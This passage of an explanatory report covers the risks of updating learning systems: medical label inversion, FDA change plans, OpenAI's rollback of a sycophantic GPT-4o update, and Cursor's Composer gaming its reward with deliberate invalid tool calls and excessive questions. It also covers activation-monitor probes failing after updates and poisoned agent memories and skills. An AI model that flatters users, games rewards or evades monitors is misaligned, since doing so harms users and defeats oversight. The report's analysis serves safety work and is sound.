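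The saved patients may not account for the whole loss. The main results also assume that 1 per cent of the patients whom the model correctly cleared died because staff paid them less attention. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model catches 90 of them. If 5 per cent of these correct warnings save a patient, four or five survive. With a specificity of 0.44, the model also clears 396 of the 900 patients who would otherwise live, and neglect kills about four of them. Those four looked healthy in the data, so a model needs a lower threshold to keep catching 90 per cent of deaths, which causes many more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impairs a model even without neglect, but their headline figures combine the effects of treatment and neglect.

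A model can also make the training data worse for a different model. In a second scenario, the hospital first used a model that predicted kidney injury and later built one that predicted death. The death model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When 5 per cent of the kidney model's correct warnings succeeded, 18 of these deaths were removed from the records, and the death model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. When half succeeded, 185 deaths were removed and specificity was 0.54.

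This damage barely changed the AUROC, a common summary of accuracy, which fell from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC might not notice the extra false alarms.

In the third scenario, the two models ran at the same time and neither was retrained. When doctors act on one model's warning, the patient's condition changes, which can make the other model's prediction out of date. This affected 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions when doctors acted on 10 per cent of correct warnings, and 5,841 when they acted on 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, the kidney model's accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33. This accuracy measure counts every outdated prediction as wrong, even if it would have proved right. Restoring an earlier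 version would not help, because neither model has changed. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after every change in a patient's treatment.

Label inversion can occur only when treatment can prevent the predicted outcome. It does not affect a model that diagnoses a condition the patient already has, because later treatment cannot change a past diagnosis.

### When retraining helps

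The evidence for label inversion still comes from simulation. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a later paper on evaluating medical AI, cites a simulation with 130,000 intensive-care admissions as evidence of the effect. Label inversion would be hard to measure in a working hospital because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

Refusing to retrain has risks too. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) mentions a hospital that temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19, because changes in the environment (the patients and their care) had altered the pattern of alerts. The fallback was the doctors' own judgement.

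*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* describes a slower decline. Without retraining, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and it increasingly underestimated admissions among high-risk children. With weekly retraining, the AUROC fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. Monthly retraining did about as well and would leave more time to test each version. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a frozen model for emergency patients had an average AUROC of 0.875 between 2018 and 2023, compared with 0.893 for one retrained every six months.

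Both of these studies simulated retraining on hospital records without simulating any effect of the predictions on care, so their results do not contradict Vaid and colleagues. Hospitals also mostly use admission forecasts to plan beds and staff, which does not prevent the admissions. Retraining is much safer for a model used this way than for one whose warnings lead doctors to prevent the outcome it predicts.

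### How approved updates can add up to a decline

A series of approved updates can make a model worse even when the labels are accurate. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A trial may show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and a later drug then has to be not much worse than the new one, so small losses can add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in software, which manufacturers can update far more often than drugs.

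If each version may be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates can lower accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent and still pass every check. Requiring each version to come within one point of the original keeps accuracy at 89 per cent or above.

Feng and colleagues use a stricter check with two measures: specificity, and sensitivity, which is the share of true cases that the model catches. If m is the score on a measure, a new version is acceptable when

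m(new) ≥ m(old) − ε

on both measures and it beats the old version on at least one. This still permits bio-creep. With ε = 0.05, suppose each version loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the two measures take turns. Every version improves on the last in some respect, but after two updates both scores are 1.25 points lower.

They simulated several approval policies. In one test, the manufacturer proposed versions that slowly deteriorated in this way. In another, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved. The table gives the specificity of the last approved version.

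| Approval policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.781 | 0.799 |

Comparing each proposed version with a fixed reference, the original model, prevented most of the decline in the first test. This worked less well in the second test because, once the model had improved, a new version could lose much of the gain and still beat the original. Comparing each proposed version with every previously approved version protected both the original performance and the later improvements.

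More checks also give unacceptable versions more chances to pass by luck. If each check independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing an unacceptable version, a manufacturer who submits 20 such versions has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one approved.

Feng and colleagues therefore give the policy in the last row an error budget. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. The policy sets the error rate αₜ of each round's check so that, over a moving window of recent rounds,

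expected number of bad approvals ≤ Σ αₜ ≤ α.

In the simulations, α was 0.2 and the window was 15 rounds. If the policy divided the budget evenly, each proposal would have about a 1.3 per cent chance of wrongly passing. The policy compares a proposal with the oldest version first and stops at the first failure, so comparing it with several versions uses no more of the budget. When a check leaves the window, the policy can reuse that check's share of the budget.

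A second policy allows more errors from a manufacturer who also delivers proven improvements. It requires

expected bad approvals / expected (1 + proven improvements) ≤ α.

With α = 0.2, a manufacturer expected to deliver four proven improvements within a window could have an average of one bad approval.

Strict checks delay good updates. When every proposed version was much better than the last, specificity averaged 0.753 over the whole run under the first policy and 0.790 when the manufacturer could release every version. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither policy can limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

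The guarantees also depend on a stable patient population. In a test where the better of two versions could later become the worse one, the first policy ended with a specificity of 0.632, compared with 0.772 for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) proposes policies for populations that change.

Some labels also arrive too late for frequent updates. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer, which researchers judge by whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. A manufacturer that updated the test monthly could release 30 versions before the results for the first were complete. Feng and colleagues add that the correct answer may be impossible to measure, because the test results would affect what patients and doctors do next.

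### What the remedies cost

The least burdensome remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the original model running in the background and compare it with the current version on the same patients. As with the spacecraft controller, the comparison helps show whether the learning or the environment caused a decline in performance. The hospital has to keep supplying the old model with data in the format it expects, but no patient is worse off.

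But when the labels have been altered, the comparison can make the wrong version look better. In the opening example, the original model predicts an 80 per cent risk for the flagged patients and the retrained model predicts 40 per cent. The table shows the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better.

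| Outcomes used for the comparison | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records after treatment | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| What would have happened without treatment | 0.16 | 0.32 |

A hospital that used its own records would approve the harmful update even after comparing it with a fixed reference. The comparison is also biased against whichever version the doctors can see, because treatment makes only that version's correct warnings look like mistakes.

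Another remedy is to record which warnings doctors acted on, then either leave those patients out of the training data or give the model an extra input that marks them. Vaid and colleagues tried both. In the retraining scenario, these methods mostly restored another measure of accuracy but not the lost specificity. In the scenario with two successive models, they made no noticeable difference when many warnings succeeded. Models also tended to rely too heavily on the extra input.

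Leaving patients out removes many of the most informative cases. In the opening example, only the 20 deteriorations the model missed would remain, so the next version would learn nothing from the kind of patient the first was good at recognising. Recording doctors' responses also takes work, and Vaid and colleagues write that hospitals would have to stop using a model until they had a system to track them. Without such a record, a hospital may have to exclude every patient the model flagged.

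A third option, which Vaid and colleagues did not test, is to withhold the warnings for a randomly chosen group of patients. These patients still receive ordinary care, so their outcomes show how accurate the warnings would have been. The hospital could use these outcomes to compare the current version fairly with a frozen one and to retrain the model on clean data.

The harm falls on the patients in that group. If the hospital in the example withholds 10 of its 100 warnings at random, about eight of them will be correct, and about four patients whom treatment would have saved will deteriorate. Ten patients are also too few for a useful estimate of the share of correct warnings. To measure it to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the hospital would have to withhold about 246 warnings, and about 98 patients whom treatment would have saved would deteriorate.

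If deterioration means death, withholding warnings is unacceptable once doctors know that they save lives. It is much easier to justify before anyone knows whether the warnings help, when it amounts to an ordinary randomised trial. A hospital group that cannot install a model everywhere at once could choose at random which hospitals receive it first. The later hospitals would supply unaltered labels only until they got the model too.

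### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Aviation authorities normally approve a fixed design.

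The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain. In August 2025, the FDA issued the guidance again, with the same three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The guidance is advisory, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer makes a significant change outside its plan without new permission, the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

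Devices that learn continuously are eligible, because the 2024 edition explicitly covers software that updates its own model automatically. It also allows updates to differ between hospitals or even individual patients. But the FDA promises only to consider such plans, weighing the device's risks and benefits. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go and discuss those limits with the agency before applying.

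The manufacturer should compare each updated version with both the original device and the most recent version to guard against bio-creep. The test data must be separate from the training data. If a version fails the manufacturer's preset criteria and the failure cannot be resolved, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

These checks still depend on the labels. The guidance includes a question about whether errors in the reference standard, the best available evidence of a patient's true condition, are independent of the device's errors. This is close to the problem of label inversion, but none of the guidance's example questions covers how treatment prompted by the device will alter the labels used to retrain it.

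In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive-care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. Treatment cannot change whether the alarm was correct, because the instability has already begun by the time the alarm sounds. The manufacturer then finds that a retrained version can predict instability before it starts. The FDA would require a new application before the manufacturer could advertise this ability, because the plan did not include it. Doctors could now prevent the predicted instability, so the labels could be inverted, with correct predictions recorded as false alarms.

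The FDA expects manufacturers to track safety and performance as they release updates. Its example questions cover how manufacturers will link adverse events to particular updates, how often they will check for changes and how they will detect a decline in performance for particular groups of patients. The guidance does not set a standard monitoring method or a time limit for detecting faults.

The guidance says even less about rollback. One of its example questions is whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". It does not say how long to keep old versions or how to test whether one still suits current patients. A manufacturer would also need to deal with the records that the withdrawn version had affected, because retraining the restored model on them could reproduce the fault.

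## OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025

Users' ratings can be a poor guide for training a chatbot because people sometimes like answers that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on such ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

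OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the following week, describes the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update was a single new version, not an example of continual learning. GPT-4o's weights stayed fixed between updates, and OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year. But some developers now retrain models on data from live use every few hours, which gives them much less time to notice a similar mistake before the next update.

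### What changed in training

In the last stage of training, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, the company said the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

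A small example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Let P be an answer's score on the primary signal, F the share of users who would give it a thumbs-up, and w the weight on those ratings. The total reward is

(1 − w)P + wF.

Suppose a candid answer has P = 0.8 and F = 0.5, and a flattering one has P = 0.5 and F = 0.9. Two separate training changes each raise w by 0.25.

| Changes made | w | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
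|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Either one | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training still favours candour if either change is made alone, but it favours flattery if both are made. Developers who tested each change only separately would miss this, but OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it.

### The checks before release

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

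Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. Although they also included questions about suicide and health, a model that encouraged a well-meaning user's bad idea could pass most of them.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. They were also more likely to return each day, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

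Only the expert testers, staff who spent time talking to the model before release, noticed a problem. Some of them thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that this hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy.

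OpenAI weighed good test results against a few people's impressions and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good.

### One signal for training and testing

The ratings helped to train the model and were also among the measures in the A/B test. In the example above, moving from candid to flattering answers raises the share of thumbs-up from 50 to 90 per cent. An A/B test based on ratings would show a large improvement, even though the score on the primary signal had fallen from 0.8 to 0.5.

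Such a test can confirm that training raised the ratings, but not that higher ratings mean better answers. A larger trial would only measure the users' preference for flattery more precisely. The image classifiers that trained themselves to be confident had the same problem, because their confidence became a poor guide to their accuracy.

OpenAI's A/B tests also compared usage and users' preferences between pairs of answers. Flattery can raise these measures too. They all record reactions over a short period, and OpenAI conceded in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

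Ratings are still useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But developers also need a measure that does not depend on whether the user is pleased. For example, they could give the model a fixed set of bad plans and count how often it praises them. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### What the rollback fixed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One had mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted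 to keep the service stable.

OpenAI detected the fault after two days of full release, which was quick given that no test measured it, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new system prompt reduced the harm sooner than a rollback could. But it relied on the faulty model to follow the new instructions, so it was not an independent fallback.

OpenAI could restore the previous version, from late March, because it still had a complete copy and people's needs had hardly changed in the month since its release. But that version was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. As with medical models, the choice of reference version mattered, because the rollback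 removed only the latest increase in sycophancy.

The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The April update probably explains few of these cases, because it was in use for less than a week and the reporting describes harm throughout the spring and summer.

The rollback also could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice, such as quitting a job because the chatbot praised a bad business plan.

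Users may also resist losing a model they like. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 13* that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o to paying users within about 24 hours. OpenAI moved to retire it permanently in February 2026, and people protested again.

### A coding model retrained every five hours

In March 2026, the coding company Cursor described a much faster update cycle for Composer, its model for writing and editing software. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. They collect billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's use of the current version, turn users' responses into rewards and use these to adjust the model's weights. They then run automated tests and release the new version if it shows no significant decline.

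The short cycle has a technical advantage because nearly all the training data comes from the version about to be updated. Data from older versions would make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. The reward also came from users' responses, so these results share some of the weakness of ChatGPT's ratings, though flattery is less likely to persuade a programmer to keep code that does not run.

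Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. One relied on the developers' practice of discarding any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as the program that reads files. On tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to make an invalid request on purpose to avoid being penalized. The developers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

The second exploit was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, and the model learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is often sensible, but nothing in the reward stopped the model from asking more and more often, and it would eventually have done very little editing. The developers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

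Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulator, because real users want their work done and will object, which turns each attempted exploit into a bug report. This is a good argument for faults that users notice quickly, but Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. If an edit contained a security flaw that took a month to surface, it would look successful until then. GPT-4o's users also gave plenty of feedback, and some of it rewarded the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw the update.

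GitHub develops its code-suggestion model more slowly than Cursor does. It trains dozens of candidates a month, tests them offline, has its own engineers use each one at work, and then gives the most promising to a small share of users. Staff trials of this kind caught the problem with GPT-4o. Cursor's five-hour cycle does not include a staff trial of each version and would leave little time for one.

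Frequent releases also create more chances for a fault to get past the checks. If each update had a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious fault that the checks missed, a company that released five updates a year would release a faulty one about every 20 years. A company that released one every five hours would do so about every three weeks. Small updates are probably less risky than large ones, but each would have to be several hundred times less risky to keep serious faults as rare.

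Frequent updates also complicate rollback. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to recognise the fault. In that time, a company that updated its model every five hours could release 14 more versions, so it would need to keep at least that many old ones. If the fault was present in every version after it first appeared, engineers with a test that detects it could find the first faulty version by repeatedly testing the middle version of the remaining range. With 14 candidates, this would take at most four tests.

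The versions released after the fault would also have learned from conversations with faulty models. Retraining a restored version on those conversations could bring the fault back, as with the altered hospital records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example of a fault spreading through training data. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of those mentioning goblins.

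The habit then spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI still had to instruct the model in its coding product not to talk about goblins.

### Monitors that read a model's activations

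A monitor can avoid depending on users' approval by reading a model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers to recognise something such as a harmful request. It calculates a score,

s = w·z + b,

where z is the list of activations and w and b are numbers fixed when developers train the probe. It raises an alarm when s reaches a threshold T. Fine-tuning the model changes z, so it can make the monitor less accurate even if nobody touches the monitor.

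In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models and applied them unchanged after the models had been updated in various ways. The main measure was again the AUROC, which here measures how well a probe ranks what it should detect above what it should ignore. After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the method. In about one case in seven it fell below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. Compressing the model by storing its weights less precisely did little damage.

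Probes for personal information degraded most. Their AUROC dropped sharply in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. The information usually remained inside the model, since new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much less damage. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests, using four base models, which had not been trained as assistants, and then applied the probes to two later models built from each. On the main set of prompts, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

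The two studies read activations at different token positions, which may explain part of their disagreement. Duan used only the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes transferred well between base and fully trained models when applied to the text itself, but only partly when applied to the position where the answer forms. Duan and Tsatsos also used different models and kinds of training, so position may not be the whole explanation.

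A probe can still rank requests correctly but misclassify some of them because its threshold is out of date. Suppose three harmless requests score 1, 2 and 3, two harmful ones score 4 and 5, and the probe flags any score above 3.5. An update that adds 1 to every score makes the probe flag a harmless request, and one that subtracts 1 makes it miss a harmful one. The AUROC is 1 in every case because the ranking doesn't change.

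Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed. Across 18 tests, false alarms at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case they rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. In the test where false alarms fell by more than half, the probe's detection of harmful prompts also dropped, from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent, and the AUROC again barely changed.

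Developers can correct the false-alarm rate with little effort and no new labels. They keep the harmless prompts they used to set the threshold, run them through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1 per cent of them. This brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2 per cent of its target in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it. Duan recommends a different repair, which maps the new activations back into the old model's activation space. When Shire and Kim tried that, it preserved the ranking but often left the false-alarm rate far from its target.

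Later stages of training seem to do less damage than the first. In four late training steps on two open models, Olmo 2 and Tulu 3, the false-alarm rate changed by less than a quarter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that in Olmo models of two sizes, the direction a probe reads hardly changed between later stages but differed from the base model's.

This is encouraging for a system like Composer, whose updates make small changes to a model that has already had most of its training, but small changes can add up. If each update raised the false-alarm rate by 5 per cent, the rate would double after 15 updates, or about three days on a five-hour cycle. The changes might instead cancel out, and none of these studies followed a probe through hundreds of updates. The problem is harder if developers also train the model to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via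 Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that the score can then fall while the undesired behaviour continues.

Developers who update this often could reset the threshold automatically before each release. But the stored harmless prompts reveal only false alarms, so developers would also need labelled harmful prompts to check whether the probe still detects them.

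## Undoing what a language-model agent has learned

A language-model agent can learn while its weights stay fixed, like the note-writing assistant in the first section. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that save something from one task and reuse it in later ones. An agent may store a memory, such as a customer's preference, and later condense many memories into a summary. It may also save successful work as a skill or adopt a workflow rule, such as when to retry a task or ask for approval.

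The survey describes an agent at step t as

Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ),

where Θ is the model's parameters, M its memory, T its tools and skills, and W its workflows. Restoring earlier weights, the remedy for the collapsing image classifiers and for GPT-4o, resets only Θ.

### A false note and its descendants

Suppose a museum uses an agent to answer emails. On Monday a visitor writes, wrongly, that the side entrance has no steps, and the agent saves the note "A visitor says the side entrance has no steps". That night it condenses its notes into a summary containing "The side entrance is step-free". On Wednesday it saves a skill for answering schools that includes an instruction to send wheelchair users to the side entrance. On Thursday it uses the skill to email directions to a school that is visiting next month.

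On Friday a member of staff finds the note and deletes it, but the summary, the skill and the email derived from it remain. The next school will get the same wrong directions, because the skill now works without the note.

The claim also gained authority at each step. It appeared in the note as a visitor's statement, in the summary as fact and in the skill as an instruction. Chen and colleagues argue that permission to store something should not imply permission to act on it. They cite *AuthMem-Bench*, which tested agents on the same claim from sources with different authority. Labelling each memory with its source's authority cut unauthorised actions from 16.9 per cent to zero over 350 pairs of cases, and the agents completed about as many authorised tasks as before. Labelling the museum's note as unverified might have kept the claim out of the skill, but adding the label on Friday would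 not change the skill or the email.

Experiments confirm that deleting the source is often not enough. In *SkillJack*, researchers planted harmful records for agents to turn into skills. After the researchers deleted the records, 80 per cent of the attacks that worked through a skill still succeeded. The skills were also harder to recognise as harmful. In one system, the detection rate was 98.5 per cent for the original records but 11.4 per cent for the skills made from them.

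### What a complete rollback covers

According to Chen and colleagues, a rollback should cover the original memory and everything derived from it:

- summaries and entries in search indexes
- skills, workflow rules and permissions
- cached plans
- files shared with people or other agents
- messages and other outputs that have left the system.

Operators should first quarantine the suspect items, so that the agent stops using them, and record which item came from which. Deleting the false note before then could destroy the evidence needed to trace the skill. Operators can then repair each item, not necessarily by deleting it. The museum's skill needs one corrected line, and the false note can stay in a restricted log for investigators.

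*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent built to keep such records. It adds new entries to its memory files without altering old ones, and an operator can trace any stored fact to the processing cycle that created it. Brady ran one copy for 23 days with a single operator, which shows that such records are practical but not that they make recovery reliable. Tracing a fact to its origin also doesn't identify the later items derived from it. Operators can find all of those only if every later item recorded what it was based on.

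Springdrift also saves versions of its whole state, which makes a cruder rollback possible. If the museum restored the agent's complete memory, skills and workflows from Monday morning, the false summary and skill would disappear even if nobody knew they existed. But the agent would also lose everything else it had learned since then, which would be three months of learning if the error took that long to find.

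Targeted repair loses less, but it can still remove useful knowledge. Chen and colleagues report on SafeEvolve, which rewrites unsafe skills and retires those that keep causing trouble. In tests of two skill-learning methods, it cut the success rate of attacks in later sessions from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but the agents' performance on useful work in those sessions also fell, from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent.

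### Descendants that nobody finds

Chen and colleagues measure the completeness of a rollback over the descendants that operators have discovered. As a fraction, this is

completeness = descendants repaired / descendants found that need repair.

The weakness is in the denominator. The table shows three possible outcomes at the museum. Sending the school a correction would count as repairing the email.

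| Descendants found | Descendants repaired | Measured completeness | Share of all three repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary | 100% | 33% |
| Summary, skill | Summary, skill | 100% | 67% |
| Summary, skill, email | Summary, skill | 67% | 67% |

The most thorough search produces the lowest score. An operator who wanted a good result would have a reason to stop looking.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend setting the scope of the check before repairs begin, then reporting which places nobody could inspect. This prevents operators from dropping difficult items later, but it doesn't help them find descendants they never knew about. Better logging helps only up to a point, because a summary may combine twenty notes into one sentence that resembles none of them.

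Operators could estimate how much their search misses by testing it on a copy of the agent. They might plant several invented facts, let the copy work for a week, and then inspect it closely to find as many descendants of those facts as possible. If the ordinary search finds 40 of 50 known descendants, it misses a fifth of them. The true miss rate is probably higher, because invented facts are easier to recognise than plausible errors.

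Another approach is to test the agent's behaviour. If staff ask how a wheelchair user should enter and the agent recommends the side entrance, some descendant remains, even if nobody knows where. A correct answer is weaker evidence that none remain, because the question may not have triggered the faulty skill. In *SkillMisevo-Bench*, another test in the survey, all 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, but only 15 caused harm in a fresh session. The other six could have passed a behavioural test with unsafe skills still in storage.

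A clean test result can also become out of date once the agent starts learning again. In *EVOMAL*, researchers planted eight harmful skills in the libraries of coding agents, which used existing skills as templates for new ones. They then removed the planted skills and let the agents continue for five rounds. By the fifth round, an agent using Qwen3 was saving new copies of the harmful pattern in 68 per cent of tasks, while agents using two other models had returned to normal immediately. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the same tests after a set number of further learning updates.

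There is little evidence on how well a language-model agent's learning can be undone. Chen and colleagues compared 12 groups of benchmarks and found that none directly tested rollback across all its stages and only two tested it in part.

### Tracing harm back to a memory

A member of staff at the museum happened to find the false note. More often, operators would notice a harmful action first and have to work out which memory caused it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the cause by changing one memory at a time and replaying what follows.

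Just before an action, they save the state of the agent and its tools. One copy continues with the original memories. In another copy, a language model edits one memory to remove the suspected harmful content while keeping the useful facts, and the agent continues from the same point. Any difference between the two runs should come from that memory, provided that the edit works as intended and the replay reproduces everything else faithfully. Since agents behave somewhat randomly, Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison and take a majority vote on four questions:

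- Did the agent's next action change?
- Did an attack stop succeeding?
- Did a rule violation disappear?
- Did the agent now complete its task?

In their example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. A harmless one looks suspicious by several surface measures, while a routine-looking one directs the payment to an attacker. Only editing the routine-looking memory prevents the theft. A filter that judged memories by their wording could easily have removed the wrong one.

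Testing memories by replay requires many extra actions. Suppose a task has ten actions and the agent retrieves five memories before each. Testing the memories retrieved before the first action takes five replays of ten actions each, testing those retrieved before the second takes five replays of nine, and so on. The whole task needs 275 replayed actions for the edited memories alone, not counting repeats for the majority vote.

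DriftGuard therefore runs replays only in advance and uses the results to train a risk model. In live use, the risk model scores each memory in a single pass before the agent acts. If r₁ to r₄ are its estimates for the four questions, it flags a memory when

max(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄) ≥ γ,

where γ is the chosen threshold. The system then edits the flagged memory before the agent uses it. Pan and colleagues report that the risk model identifies harmful memories accurately and costs about as much to run as a lightweight safety filter.

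Changing one memory at a time can miss an error that several memories share. If the museum's agent retrieves both the false note and the summary, editing either one leaves the other in place, and the agent sends the same email. Both memories may therefore appear harmless. Testing every combination of five memories would catch this, but would take 31 replays before each action instead of five.

Like the probes in the previous section, the risk model may also become less accurate as the agent learns, even if nobody changes it. It predicts how an agent will respond to a memory, based on how agents responded in the replays. An agent with new skills might ignore a memory it used to follow, or follow one it used to ignore, so developers would need to test the risk model on fresh replays.

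Editing a flagged memory can prevent the immediate harm, but it doesn't repair a skill that already contains the same mistake. DriftGuard is most useful for finding where to start a rollback.

### Replaceable skills under a fixed planner

Tracing a fault is easier when the parts that learn are separate. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, built a simulated robot whose planner never changes. The planner chooses among skill modules, each with its own parameters and version number. Reinforcement learning retrains the modules, and updating one doesn't alter the others. If the robot's behaviour changes while its surroundings stay the same, a new module version must be responsible.

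Before the robot uses a new version, the version must pass a gate that tests it on episodes kept out of its training and compares it with the version in use. If a detector finds a drop in performance after release, the robot returns to the previous version. A separate runtime layer works like a shield, checking each action against safety rules regardless of which module proposed it.

Qin and colleagues tested the gate and the dip detector on 12 deliberately faulty versions. The gate stopped all 12, but it also rejected 22.5 per cent of sound updates. They warn that their calibration of the gate nearly guaranteed the perfect score, so the score is weak evidence that the gate would stop subtler faults. The detector caught nine of the 12. All three misses came from the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, so the detector may fail consistently under some conditions.

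The runtime layer cut safety violations by 98 to 100 per cent on five of the six tasks and by 34.9 per cent on the sixth, but the robot completed none of them. The researchers had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace, and one of the four safety rules discarded the robot's entire action on 75 to 100 per cent of steps. The test counted only violations, so a robot that hardly moved could get a nearly perfect score.

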